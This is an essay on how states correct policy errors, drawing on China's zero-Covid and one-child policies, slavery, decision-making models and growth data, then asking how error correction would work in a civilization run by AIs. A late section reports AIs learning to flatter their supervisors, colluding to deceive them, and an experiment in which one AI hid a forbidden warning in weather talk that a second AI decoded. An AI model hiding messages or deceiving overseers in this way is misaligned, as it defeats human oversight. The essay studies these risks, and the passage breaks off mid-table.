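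By then Xi had tied the policy closely to his own leadership. In May 2022, during a roughly two-month lockdown of most of Shanghai's 25 million people, the party's top committee promised to fight anyone who doubted or distorted the policy. When the head of the World Health Organization called zero-Covid unsustainable, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Local officials could lose their jobs over an outbreak but rarely lost them over an excessive lockdown. In mid-November the northern city of Shijiazhuang stopped mass testing, which many people took for a trial of reopening, but it resumed testing about a week later.

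On 24 November an apartment fire killed ten people in Urumqi, in the far west. Residents there had lived under restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed Covid barriers had slowed the rescue, though officials denied this. Crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, holding up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. Some called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions.

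The protests probably sped up the decision, but they were not its only cause. The government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, the economy was suffering, and record daily infections suggested the policy was failing anyway. Officials had not prepared for the change. They reopened in winter, and pharmacies ran out of fever medicine within days.

The government reported about 83,000 hospital deaths by early February 2023, and that month the party's leaders declared their handling of the pandemic a miracle in human history. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January alone. They counted obituaries of staff at three universities, then used internet searches for words such as "crematorium" to extend the estimate to the rest of the country. University staff are not typical of China's population, and the uncertainty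 range runs from 0.7 million to 4.4 million. Official data that might have narrowed it are scarce. Zhejiang province published figures showing 73 per cent more cremations in the first quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, but they soon disappeared from its website.

Even so, China's record compares well with those of many democracies. An estimate of 1.87 million deaths is about 1.3 per thousand people. The United States had about 1.1 million confirmed Covid deaths by the end of 2022, or 3.3 per thousand, and Britain's rate was similar. At the American rate, China would have lost about 4.7 million people. The two countries' rates would be close only at the top of Xiao and colleagues' range. India also did badly, with 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 as estimated by the World Health Organization. The Indian government rejected that figure, but Indian reporters could at least count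 funeral pyres and publish the results.

Some democracies did better than China. New Zealand also closed its borders and eliminated the virus, but in October 2021 its government announced that it would give up elimination. It vaccinated most of the population before reopening, and by the end of 2022 it had lost fewer than 0.5 people per thousand. Confirmed deaths in Japan and South Korea were also well below one per thousand. New Zealand's task was easier because it is a remote country of five million people, but China had very strong controls and almost three years to prepare. Much of China's toll that winter therefore came from its government's failure to plan an exit while its leader was still defending the policy.

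### The trials that Beijing stopped

The party has learned most readily how to achieve what it already wanted, such as larger harvests or more exports. When a trial cast doubt on a policy the leadership had staked its authority on, good results were not enough to change it. In 1985 Liang Zhongtang, who had argued against the one-child limit, won permission for Yicheng, a county in northern China, to let couples have two children. The county's population grew more slowly than the country's, but the national limit lasted another thirty years.

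The party was even stricter about trials that affected its own rule. In December 1998, officials in Buyun, a township in Sichuan, let residents directly elect the head of the township government, the first such election in China. The central authorities declared the election unconstitutional and did not let the practice spread. The party had, however, changed the rules to allow household contracts and foreign-owned factories, which had also been unconstitutional.

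Zhao Ziyang's career shows the same difference in how the party treated economic and political reform. His farm trials in Sichuan helped make him premier, and he later became head of the party. In 1989 he opposed using the army against protesters who wanted political reform. The party removed him, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

The party took some steps to prevent another disaster like those under Mao. In 1981 it formally acknowledged that he had made grave errors, though it ranked them below his achievements. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms, but no court or opposition party could protect that limit when Xi wanted to remove it. The national legislature abolished it in March 2018 by 2,958 votes to two.

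## What the cases share and what data from many countries add

The table compares the six cases, with a separate row for each country or episode that took its own course. Both times in each row start from the first clear warning, which for slavery means the first organized campaign against it and for Russian serfdom means Radishchev's book of 1790. Most of the times are approximate.

| Case | Who knew early | Time to admission | Time to reversal | What forced the change |
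|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: Bihar famine | Critics of the state government, late 1966 | 6 months | 6 months | Public criticism, an election, American grain |
| China: Great Leap Forward | Party leaders, April 1958 | 2½ years, in part | 3 years | Mao changed his mind |
| Tanzania: forced villages | Villagers and local officials, from 1973 | Never, except for faults in execution | 3 years, but the villages stayed | Most people had moved; peasants neglected communal fields |
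| India: forced sterilization | Villagers and the Intelligence Bureau, 1976 | 1 year | 1 year | An election |
| China: one-child limit | A critic at official meetings, about 1980 | 33 years, as too strict | 35 years | Too few births |
| Britain: slavery | Campaigners, 1787 | 5 years for the slave trade, 46 for slavery | 51 years | Petitions, a slave revolt, a wider vote |
| United States: slavery | Campaigners, 1775 | Varied by state | 90 years | Civil war |
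| France: slavery | Campaigners, 1788 | 6 years, then revoked | 60 years | Slave revolt, two revolutions |
| Russia: serfdom | Radishchev, 1790 | 66 years, in public | 71 years | A lost war, fear of revolt |
| China: collective farming | Party leaders, about 1961 | 20 years | 23 years | Mao's death, successful trials |

Rulers seldom delayed because they didn't know about the harm. In every case in the table, someone described it early, and the news usually reached the rulers soon afterwards. The main exception is the winter of 1959–60, when China's leaders had punished their critics and seem not to have known how many people were dying.

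Admission took much longer, especially in autocracies, where it accounted for 33 of the 35 years of the one-child limit and 66 of the 71 years in the Russian row. Once the rulers admitted the problem, they changed the policy within a few years. Britain was slow to act on the slave trade even after admitting the problem. Parliament banned the trade only fifteen years after the Commons had voted to end it. The northern United States gave up slavery fairly early, but that did little for people enslaved in states that could block a constitutional amendment.

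The cases differ in state capacity and foreign help, which have little to do with elections. A capable state carries out its decisions faster, whether good or bad. Maharashtra's administration ran relief works that Bihar's could not, and China's managed 20.7 million sterilizations in one year, while Tanzania's was too weak to stop people from leaving. Foreign help also kept some death tolls down. American grain fed Bihar and aid fed Tanzania, but China was exporting grain as its famine began. So we should not credit all the lives saved in India to its voters, or all those saved in Tanzania to Nyerere's restraint.

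The victims' political influence mattered under both kinds of regime. Indian men whom officials had forcibly sterilized could vote against the government a year later, while enslaved Americans had no vote. Tanzania had no competitive elections, but Kilimanjaro's coffee growers had relatives in the senior bureaucracy and mostly avoided being moved to new villages.

Ten rows are too few to separate these influences. A simple model helps show what sharing power should do by itself, and data from many countries allow a partial test of its prediction.

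### Two reviewers

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organizing decision-makers who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a junior manager reviews each project and a senior manager then reviews the ones the junior approved, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, either manager can start a project without the other's approval.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If one approval is enough, a good project fails only when both reject it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so 96 per cent pass.

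| Who must approve | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 30% |
| Both reviewers | 64% | 9% |
| Either reviewer | 96% | 51% |

The polyarchy therefore starts more good projects than the hierarchy, but also more than five times as many bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much good projects gain and bad ones lose. If there are 100 of each, and each good project gains one unit and each bad one loses one, the hierarchy gains 64 and loses 9, for a net gain of 55, while the polyarchy nets only 45. If reviewers still approve 80 per cent of good projects but only 10 per cent of bad ones, the polyarchy nets 77 and the hierarchy 63. The two systems' net gains are equal when reviewers approve 20 per cent of bad projects.

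Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchy were the more plausible ones. That may be right for business investments, where a firm can usually lose no more than it put in, but a government can lose far more. If each bad project in the original example loses ten units instead of one, the hierarchy loses 26 units overall and the polyarchy loses 414. So under this model, policies that might kill millions should require more than one approval.

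The two-approval system, though called a "hierarchy", looks more like a parliament with two chambers, or a president who needs the consent of a legislature, than a dictatorship. A dictator who consults nobody is the single reviewer in the first row of the table, so this is not an argument for dictatorship. Mao's China had something close to a second reviewer until Lushan, when Mao removed the colleague who had tried to act as one.

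Repealing a disastrous policy, however, requires approval from the same reviewers. One reviewer would approve a good proposal such as a repeal 80 per cent of the time, but three reviewers with vetoes would all approve it only 51 per cent of the time. Vetoes keep out bad policies, but they also make it harder to repeal those that get through or that, like American slavery, existed before the vetoes did.

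Committees can do better than strict vetoes. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives a formula for how many votes a committee should require. Suppose each member approves 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, good and bad projects are equally common, and a bad one loses ten times what a good one gains. A committee of five should then require four votes, but a committee of 101 should require only 52, just over half, because even a small majority among so many independent judges is strong evidence.

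By the same formula, requiring 25 of 33 states to ratify an amendment makes sense only if a bad amendment does about a billion times as much harm as a good one does good. This comparison is unfair to the American founders in one respect, because the formula assumes that everyone is trying to answer the same question, and they designed the rule partly to protect each state's interests. But it shows how much a rule for protecting interests can differ from a rule for finding mistakes.

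Sah also points out that reviewers adapt. A manager whose approval is final has reason to be stricter, and knows that others have already turned down some of the proposals. This reduces the number of bad projects a polyarchy starts. Sah thinks second chances matter most for unfamiliar ideas, which even experts find hard to judge. When photocopying became feasible, nearly every large office-equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for it. Household farming in China began in a similar way, when two provincial leaders allowed it after the central leadership had rejected it.

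### Nine independent provinces

Pluralism may start more bad projects, but it has some protection against disaster because mistakes made separately seldom all happen together. Suppose any decision about how to farm has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. One ruler may decide for the whole country, or nine provinces may each decide for themselves.

| | One ruler | Nine independent provinces |
|---|---|---|
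| Average share of the country that fails | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of failure everywhere | 40% | 0.03% |
| Chance of failure nowhere | 60% | 1% |

The chance that all nine fail is 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003. The provinces make as many mistakes on average as the single ruler does, but they almost never all fail or all succeed at once. People in at least one province are therefore nearly always suffering from a bad local decision, but there is also nearly always a province where things went well, which the others can copy.

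All of this depends on the provinces deciding independently. Suppose that one time in ten all nine provinces follow the same lead, and the rest of the time they decide separately. The chance of failure everywhere rises to about 4 per cent, roughly 150 times higher than before. China had more than twenty provinces in 1958, but their leaders were watching Mao and one another, so the number of separate decisions was much smaller. Provinces can also make similar decisions without any pressure from the capital. The American slave states made their own laws, and all of them kept slavery because their voters had similar interests. India and China both adopted population targets partly because they had heard the same foreign theories. Many copies of one AI might likewise share the same blind spots.

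Sah makes the general argument with an analogy to investment. Dividing a fortune among many randomly chosen managers gives the same average return as giving it all to one, but the result varies less. For the same reason, he predicts that centralized societies will have more extreme records, good and bad. Such a society may get a Lee Kuan Yew, who presided over Singapore's rise, or an Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

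Sah notes that a country may take many years to recover if its wealth and institutions fall below some threshold, so one terrible ruler can do more lasting harm than one excellent ruler does good. Rulers also choose officials, who then choose others. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people make the appointments.

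Defenders of central authority reasonably answer that a society with only a few powerful posts will take more care in filling them. Imperial China, for example, selected its officials by examination for centuries. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass the test, and that selectors tend to look for qualities that were useful in the past. Having many decision-makers gives some protection against selecting for the wrong qualities. Central authority can also improve coordination, for example by giving a country fighting smallpox one vaccination plan instead of nine unconnected ones. The table of nine provinces leaves out this benefit.

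### The spread of growth rates

Economic growth is the easiest outcome to compare across many countries. It is a poor measure of some errors, since a country can enslave people while its economy grows, but a famine or a ruinous plan usually reduces growth.

Economic growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found this over short and long periods, both between countries and within the same country over time. He used records for more than 180 states and territories, some going back to 1789. The blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* cites a 2002 article by Almeida and Ferreira, which put the variance of growth in dictatorships at 4.5 times that in democracies. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so growth in a typical dictatorship was about twice as far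 from the average as growth in a typical democracy.

Average growth differs little between democracies and autocracies with working institutions, such as a ruling party, but it is lower in personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared 176 countries between 1961 and 2010 and found average annual growth of 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country 64 per cent richer. Growth rates were more spread out in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

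The institutionalized autocracies therefore look much as Sah's investment analogy would predict, with nearly the same average as democracies but more variation. The personalist ones do worse, so something besides luck must be holding them back. Blattman and colleagues find signs of low private investment, poor public services and more conflict in these regimes. They also suggest that subordinates who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear.

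Blattman and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for its income in the previous four years, because richer or calmer countries might be less likely to fall under personal rule. They repeated the analysis with eight ways of identifying autocracies and six measures of personal rule. Not every version linked autocracy to slower growth, but in those that did, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes. This does not prove that personal rule slows growth, because a crisis that the income figures miss could both slow growth and help one man take control.

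Growth collapses matter more than average growth for judging how well states correct errors. In *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2016) looked separately at periods when growth sped up and when it slowed down. Party-run autocracies gained more than democracies when growth sped up, but democracies were more likely to avoid large collapses. China under the Communist Party has had both fast growth and a large collapse.

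### When a leader dies

A wide spread of growth rates does not prove that rulers cause it. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly 2011) lists two other explanations. Autocratic systems might produce extreme growth rates whoever is in charge, or democracies might be better at absorbing outside shocks, such as a fall in export prices.

Comparing leaders is difficult because countries often change them when the economy is doing badly, and growth might then have recovered anyway. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Among 1,108 national leaders between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data. They compared average growth in the five years before and after each death, leaving out the year of the death, and tested whether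 the change was larger than the country's normal variation in growth.

Jones and Olken estimate that in autocracies, a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six others, raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. They found no detectable effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was strong where there were no political parties and absent where parties existed. China grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. In Mozambique, output shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, then grew by 2.4 per cent under his successor.

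Despite those two examples, a dictator's death made little difference to growth on average, because growth fell about as often as it rose. The new leader came from the same pool of possible leaders as the old one, and could be better or worse. This is close to what Sah's model predicts, and it is a serious weakness for a system that can correct its mistakes only when the leader dies. The leader's age and time in office did not predict whether growth would rise or fall.

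When Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, the unusual changes disappeared, which supports the method. But 57 deaths is a small number to divide between types of regime, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in democracies. China also fits the finding about parties poorly, since its party was very powerful and its policies still changed greatly after Mao died. A party limits its leader only if its other members can safely disagree with him.

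### Exaggerated growth

Autocracies report their own growth figures, and some falsify them. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) checked the figures against satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and is hard to fake. He used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported output in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

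Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, because autocracies might just use light differently, for instance by building factories instead of street lamps. He found that the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks. The pattern of exaggeration also points to deliberate falsification. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explains that the inflated numbers are mostly in public investment and government spending. Trade figures, which other countries can check against their own, are inflated less.

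If we reduce the autocratic growth rates that Blattman and colleagues report by the proportion he estimates, average growth falls from 2.31 per cent a year to about 1.7 in institutionalized autocracies, and from 1.37 to about 1.0 in personalist ones. The near tie between democracies and institutionalized autocracies then becomes a clear lead for democracies. This correction is rough because the two studies cover different years and classify countries differently.

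Growth rates still vary more among autocracies after a correction for exaggeration. If autocracies inflated every growth rate by 35 per cent, they would increase the variance by 82 per cent. Removing that increase would reduce Almeida and Ferreira's ratio from 4.5 to about 2.5. Governments that hide their collapses would have the opposite effect and make the spread look narrower than it is. In both cases, the figures are least reliable where a ruler has most to hide, as with China's harvest reports in 1958.

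### Income and child deaths

Averages still matter to people who live under one system or the other. In a review of research on democracy's effects, Tudor (2025) counted fifteen growth studies from the previous decade that covered most of the world and at least thirty years. Thirteen found a clear benefit from democracy, and two found a benefit under certain conditions. The studies generally estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by 10 to 20 per cent in the long run. If that gain took 25 years to arrive, it would add 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which is useful but small compared with the difference in growth between good and bad dictators.

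Researchers did not always agree on this, and Knutsen wrote in 2018 that the usual conclusion was that nobody knew for sure. Many early studies found that democracy brought no benefit or even did harm, but he notes that they tended to include only the more successful autocracies. Later studies covered more countries and allowed more time for a change of regime to have an effect.

The evidence on health is stronger. Tudor reports that in worldwide data from 1962 to 2002, democracies had seventeen fewer infant deaths per thousand births than autocracies, after researchers allowed for other causes. That would mean 17,000 fewer infant deaths a year in a country with a million annual births.

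One of the studies she describes followed tens of thousands of mothers in sub-Saharan Africa and compared children born to the same woman before and after a country introduced multiparty elections. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between families, such as the mother's education. Infant deaths fell where the election brought in a new leader but not where it confirmed the old one. That fits India in 1967 and 1977, when new governments admitted what their predecessors had denied. However, a country that manages to replace its leader may also be improving in other ways.

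Some autocracies are exceptions. In the 1980s, life expectancy was much higher in China than in India, and Cuba reports a lower infant death rate than the United States. Cuba's figure is probably too low. The country records unusually many deaths just before birth compared with deaths just after, which suggests that doctors under pressure record some infant deaths as fetal deaths, which are left out of the rate. Even so, Cuba trained many doctors and gave everyone free care.

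Two prominent studies, one by the political scientist Michael Ross and one he co-wrote, dispute the general finding. Ross argued in 2006 that earlier researchers had left out autocracies with good health records because data on them were missing. Knutsen found the reverse flaw in early work on growth, and both flaws show how much results can depend on which countries are included.

Democracy's advantage on infant deaths also does not extend to every measure of child health. Tudor finds no such advantage in child malnutrition, immunization or the prevention of diarrhoea. India's voters likewise stopped famine but did little about chronic hunger.

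### Divided Europe and unified China

A world of several states can also keep one state's mistakes from spreading to the others, even if all of them are autocracies. After Rome fell, no ruler united most of Europe for more than a few decades, while a single government ruled China for about 1,000 of the first 1,800 years AD. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that unified rule made China richer in quiet times and more fragile in bad ones.

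Unity saved China money because it did not need many armies to guard its provinces against one another. In 1750, its taxes per person equalled about 6 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence, compared with 27 per cent in Europe. But when the single state collapsed, nearly everything collapsed with it. China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million, during the Mongol conquest of the thirteenth century. Ko and colleagues count five wars before 1750 that each killed more than five million people in China, and two in Europe, although Europeans fought one another much more often.

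Their own theory weakens the comparison. They argue that China united because it faced a constant threat from nomads on the northern steppe, whereas Europe's invaders were weaker and came from several directions. If so, the steppe may explain both China's unity and its disasters. A divided China would still have had the Mongols next door and might have done no better against them. Also, most of the shocks they study were invasions rather than policy mistakes. And division gave no protection against a danger that spread across borders, such as the Black Death, which struck nearly all of Europe's independent states within a few years in the fourteenth century.

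The historian Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* that the lasting absence of an empire was the most important precondition for Europe's later wealth. His evidence bears more directly on how states correct errors. In the early fifteenth century, China's Ming dynasty sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean, until the court lost interest and ended the voyages. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of the book, quotes Scheidel's description of the voyages as "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". Nobody else in China could continue them. In Europe, the king of Portugal turned down Christopher Columbus, who then found a sponsor in Spain.

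Columbus's voyage shows both the benefits and the harms possible under Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which one reviewer can approve a plan that another has rejected. The Portuguese experts were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. Spain approved the plan anyway, and he reached the Americas by chance. Spain became rich, while the people already living there suffered conquest, forced labour and epidemics that killed most of them.

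Koyama also summarizes the argument that thinkers in trouble could move to another country, and that one state could correct another's mistakes. Europe's conservatives could not agree to silence the same people everywhere, as a Chinese emperor could do throughout his empire. He finds Scheidel fairly persuasive but says nobody yet knows how much division mattered compared with other causes. A review in Reason points out that Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before its economy took off, so division alone cannot have been enough.

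Scheidel told Stanford News (2019) that Rome's collapse let Europeans experiment and compete, but he writes in Rorotoko that their political division caused a great deal of suffering in Europe and elsewhere. The finding that Europe's wars were frequent but less deadly depends on stopping the count in 1750. In the twentieth century, rivalry between European states led to two world wars that killed tens of millions of people.

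Rivalry between states can expose a wrong or prolong it. Defeat by other powers helped persuade Alexander II to free the serfs. But a state that gives up a cruel but profitable practice may see its rivals take over the business, as British campaigners feared when France was about to revive its slave trade in 1814.

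## What changes when rulers and citizens are AIs

Human states have abandoned large errors after voters removed a government, a ruler died or a rival won a war. An AI successor civilization might have no independent voters, mortal rulers or rivals. Anyone who argues from political history to AI therefore has to show that these causes of correction would still work among AIs, or that something could replace them.

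Ramez Naam argues that plural societies have the better record, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who prefers a singleton, a single authority over the whole world. But in the plural world he defends, billions of people have AIs of their own, so his argument does not directly cover a society that AIs run for themselves.

Goldstein and Salib rely instead on voters' ability to notice when things are going badly. They expect this ability to matter more in the far future, because people will be less certain which policies work in unfamiliar conditions and a bad policy could last much longer, for example under a dictator who lives for centuries.

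Goldstein and Salib also use invented figures to argue against betting on a wise ruler. Suppose a small group of good people has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power permanently, and success would lead to a future half as good as the best possible one. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt is worth 10 per cent of the best future on average. A democratic society certain to reach 45 per cent would be far better, and the group would need a 90 per cent chance of success to match it. They also consider a democratic society that reaches only 15 per cent, which the group could match with a 30 per cent chance. So the case for pluralism depends partly on how well one expects a democratic society to do.

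Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* takes the United States Constitution as a model for a society of many AIs. The Constitution gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another, which made government slower but tyranny less likely. AIs with conflicting goals might restrain one another similarly. This precedent is mixed, because the vetoes that restrained the federal government also kept it from abolishing slavery.

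### The case for a single authority

Rival states arm themselves, race one another and sometimes fight. Advanced AI could make this more dangerous, because a government that fears falling behind may hand decisions to AIs it has not properly tested. A single authority would have no rivals to race, and it might also allow more time for careful thought. Communities under competitive pressure tend to adopt whatever beliefs help them win, which may differ from those they would reach after calm discussion.

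The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which a society safe from catastrophe works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a free society could do this. At 3 per cent growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, so a society could not spend two centuries preparing for that change unless someone blocked the growth. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson worries that a central power strong enough to hold back competition while everyone reflects could also fix its own values in place. Competition can also help thinkers, since a community without rivals can keep spending resources on a project that hardly anyone likes.

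Rivalry is still dangerous, because a war could kill everyone who might have corrected an error. But an attempt to build a singleton could itself start such a war. Foresight Institute points out that a government has a reason to strike first if it believes a rival will soon be able to take over the world, even if that belief is false. This danger would pass once a singleton was secure, so it is a stronger argument against trying to create a singleton than against living under one.

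Rival powers might also be able to keep the peace without a single ruler. MacAskill suggests in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that two countries could design all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty, and let each check that the other had done so. Checking this would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### Rulers who do not die

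China abandoned collective farming only after Mao died. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An AI ruler would not age, and with copies stored in many places it could survive accidents and assassination attempts.

MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s or train an AI that closely imitated him. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. According to Forethought's essay, such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. The copies would replace both his successor and the colleagues who might have overthrown him.

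Some current rulers have shown interest in living longer. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law recounts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that microphones at a Beijing parade in September 2025 picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Chinese platforms then suppressed discussion of the remarks.

The deaths of rulers may matter less than these examples suggest. *AGI and Lock-in* reports an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. But the average is a poor guide to the most secure rulers, such as Mao, who kept power until he died. Jones and Olken also found that economic growth fell after an autocrat's death about as often as it rose. A society with ageless rulers would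 therefore lose a chance of change, though that change would not reliably be an improvement.

Hanson also argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, yet their aims often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but people have to keep changing it.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a way around this. An institution could store its original AI and restart it whenever an important decision came up. It could brief several copies differently, let them argue and take a majority vote. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. But restarted copies would have to learn about a changed world, and what they learned might change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might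 alter its values, but this would end progress in philosophy. It would also prevent the institution from correcting mistakes in those values.

A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure forty more, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period carries a 5 per cent risk of losing power. The government would then have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If every period carried the same risk but lasted only ten years, it would have almost no chance of ruling that long. The figures are invented, and the risk might well grow as the periods lengthened, but they show how a government with ordinary security could become very hard to remove.

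### Citizens who approve by design

Human rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Tanzanian villagers neglected communal fields, and Chinese peasants resisted birth limits until the government relaxed them. Many rebellions have succeeded because the army or police joined in or did not intervene. An AI ruler whose soldiers were loyal AIs would not face that danger.

Its citizens might not want to rebel anyway. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could have a population that sincerely approves of the regime. The dictator would have little need for censorship or secret police and could even hold fair elections. Nobody could learn from the results whether the policies were good, because the government would have chosen the voters' standards.

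This could also happen without a dictator. Forethought's essay cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Morality may advance the same way. If each generation could design the next to share its views, a democratic society might make its current moral opinions permanent.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the AIs serving a ruler may have goals of their own. Poor AIs, for example, might demand a share of the wealth, and the ruler would have to bargain with them as past rulers did with their subjects. Such resistance is plausible, but it depends on the ruler failing to give the AIs the goals he wanted. Researchers are trying to make such failures rare, with good reason, since an AI with unintended goals could be dangerous to everyone. But their progress would also weaken this check on rulers.

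Designed citizens are a problem for democracies too, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. AIs are cheap to copy, and their makers can adjust their opinions. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create enough voters to decide the election. The three-fifths clause gave American slaveholders a smaller version of this advantage.

Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that only carry out someone else's wishes, capping AIs' total share of the vote, and preventing majorities from taking away some rights. The cap protects human voters, so it would do nothing in a civilization where only AIs held power. Such a civilization would still have to decide which AIs had opinions of their own, and those it wrongly excluded could not vote to correct the mistake.

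### What an AI ruler could know

Chinese officials hid the famine in 1959 because they could lose their posts, or worse, for telling the truth. An AI official might not care about promotion or prison. Its ruler could test it in simulated emergencies, question a fresh copy with no record to defend, and perhaps read its thoughts directly. A central government of AIs might learn about a disaster sooner than Mao did.

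Accurate reports would remove one cause of delay, but usually not the main one, which was the rulers' reluctance to admit that a policy was wrong. They might have saved millions of lives in China in the winter of 1959–60, but would have done less to end the one-child policy.

AI officials might also mislead their rulers even if they don't fear for their careers. If an AI's makers reward reports that please them, it may learn to write pleasing reports. AIs may also be able to work together to deceive their supervisors. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI secret bad news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, though it could talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers were baffled, but a second AI worked out the warning.

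Goldstein and Salib doubt that even a very capable central planner could collect all the information it needed. Much of what workers and consumers know is tacit, and they reveal it only through the choices they make when they face real prices. This argument, which is close to Scott's point about practical knowledge, is persuasive about humans but may be less true of AI citizens, whose minds a ruler could copy or inspect.

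Censorship creates another difficulty, because AIs learn from what people write. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued that AI could make dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. According to a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". One of the three later conceded in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) that these were really claims about what was plausible. He welcomed the work of the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had tested a similar idea.

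Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports, from an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data, that the AI became less accurate at censoring as repression increased, especially during political crises. More data did not easily fix this. People under repression censor themselves, which leaves the AI fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Law adds that Chinese internet users keep inventing puns and coded phrases, so platforms still need human censors.

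*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes another problem, which better data would reduce but not remove. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning a protest. A system that identifies 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag about 10,000 people who were not involved. A more cautious setting might wrongly flag only 1,000 people but miss 50 of the organizers. A government may switch back and forth between the two settings, because wrongly flagging so many people angers the public and missing so many organizers leaves the ruler vulnerable.

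These findings concern human citizens who can hide their opinions from an AI censor. A ruler who could read AI citizens' minds would mostly avoid this problem. If the ruler could not read their minds, and its officials had learned about society from censored records, even honest officials would give it a distorted picture of society.

### Many models and few independent judges

A million copies of one AI would provide little of the protection that comes from independent decisions, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the rest. Different AIs should provide more, but current language models are less independent of one another than one would expect from their number.

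*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. However, independent judges would also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

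Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how likely models were to make each mistake. After adjusting for this, they found that pairs among their 38 models still shared more errors than expected, on average.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated how many independent judges would be equivalent to a panel of nine such models from seven model families. The models' tasks included judging whether one sentence followed from another. By a standard formula, *n* judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together.

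| Average correlation of errors | 9 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
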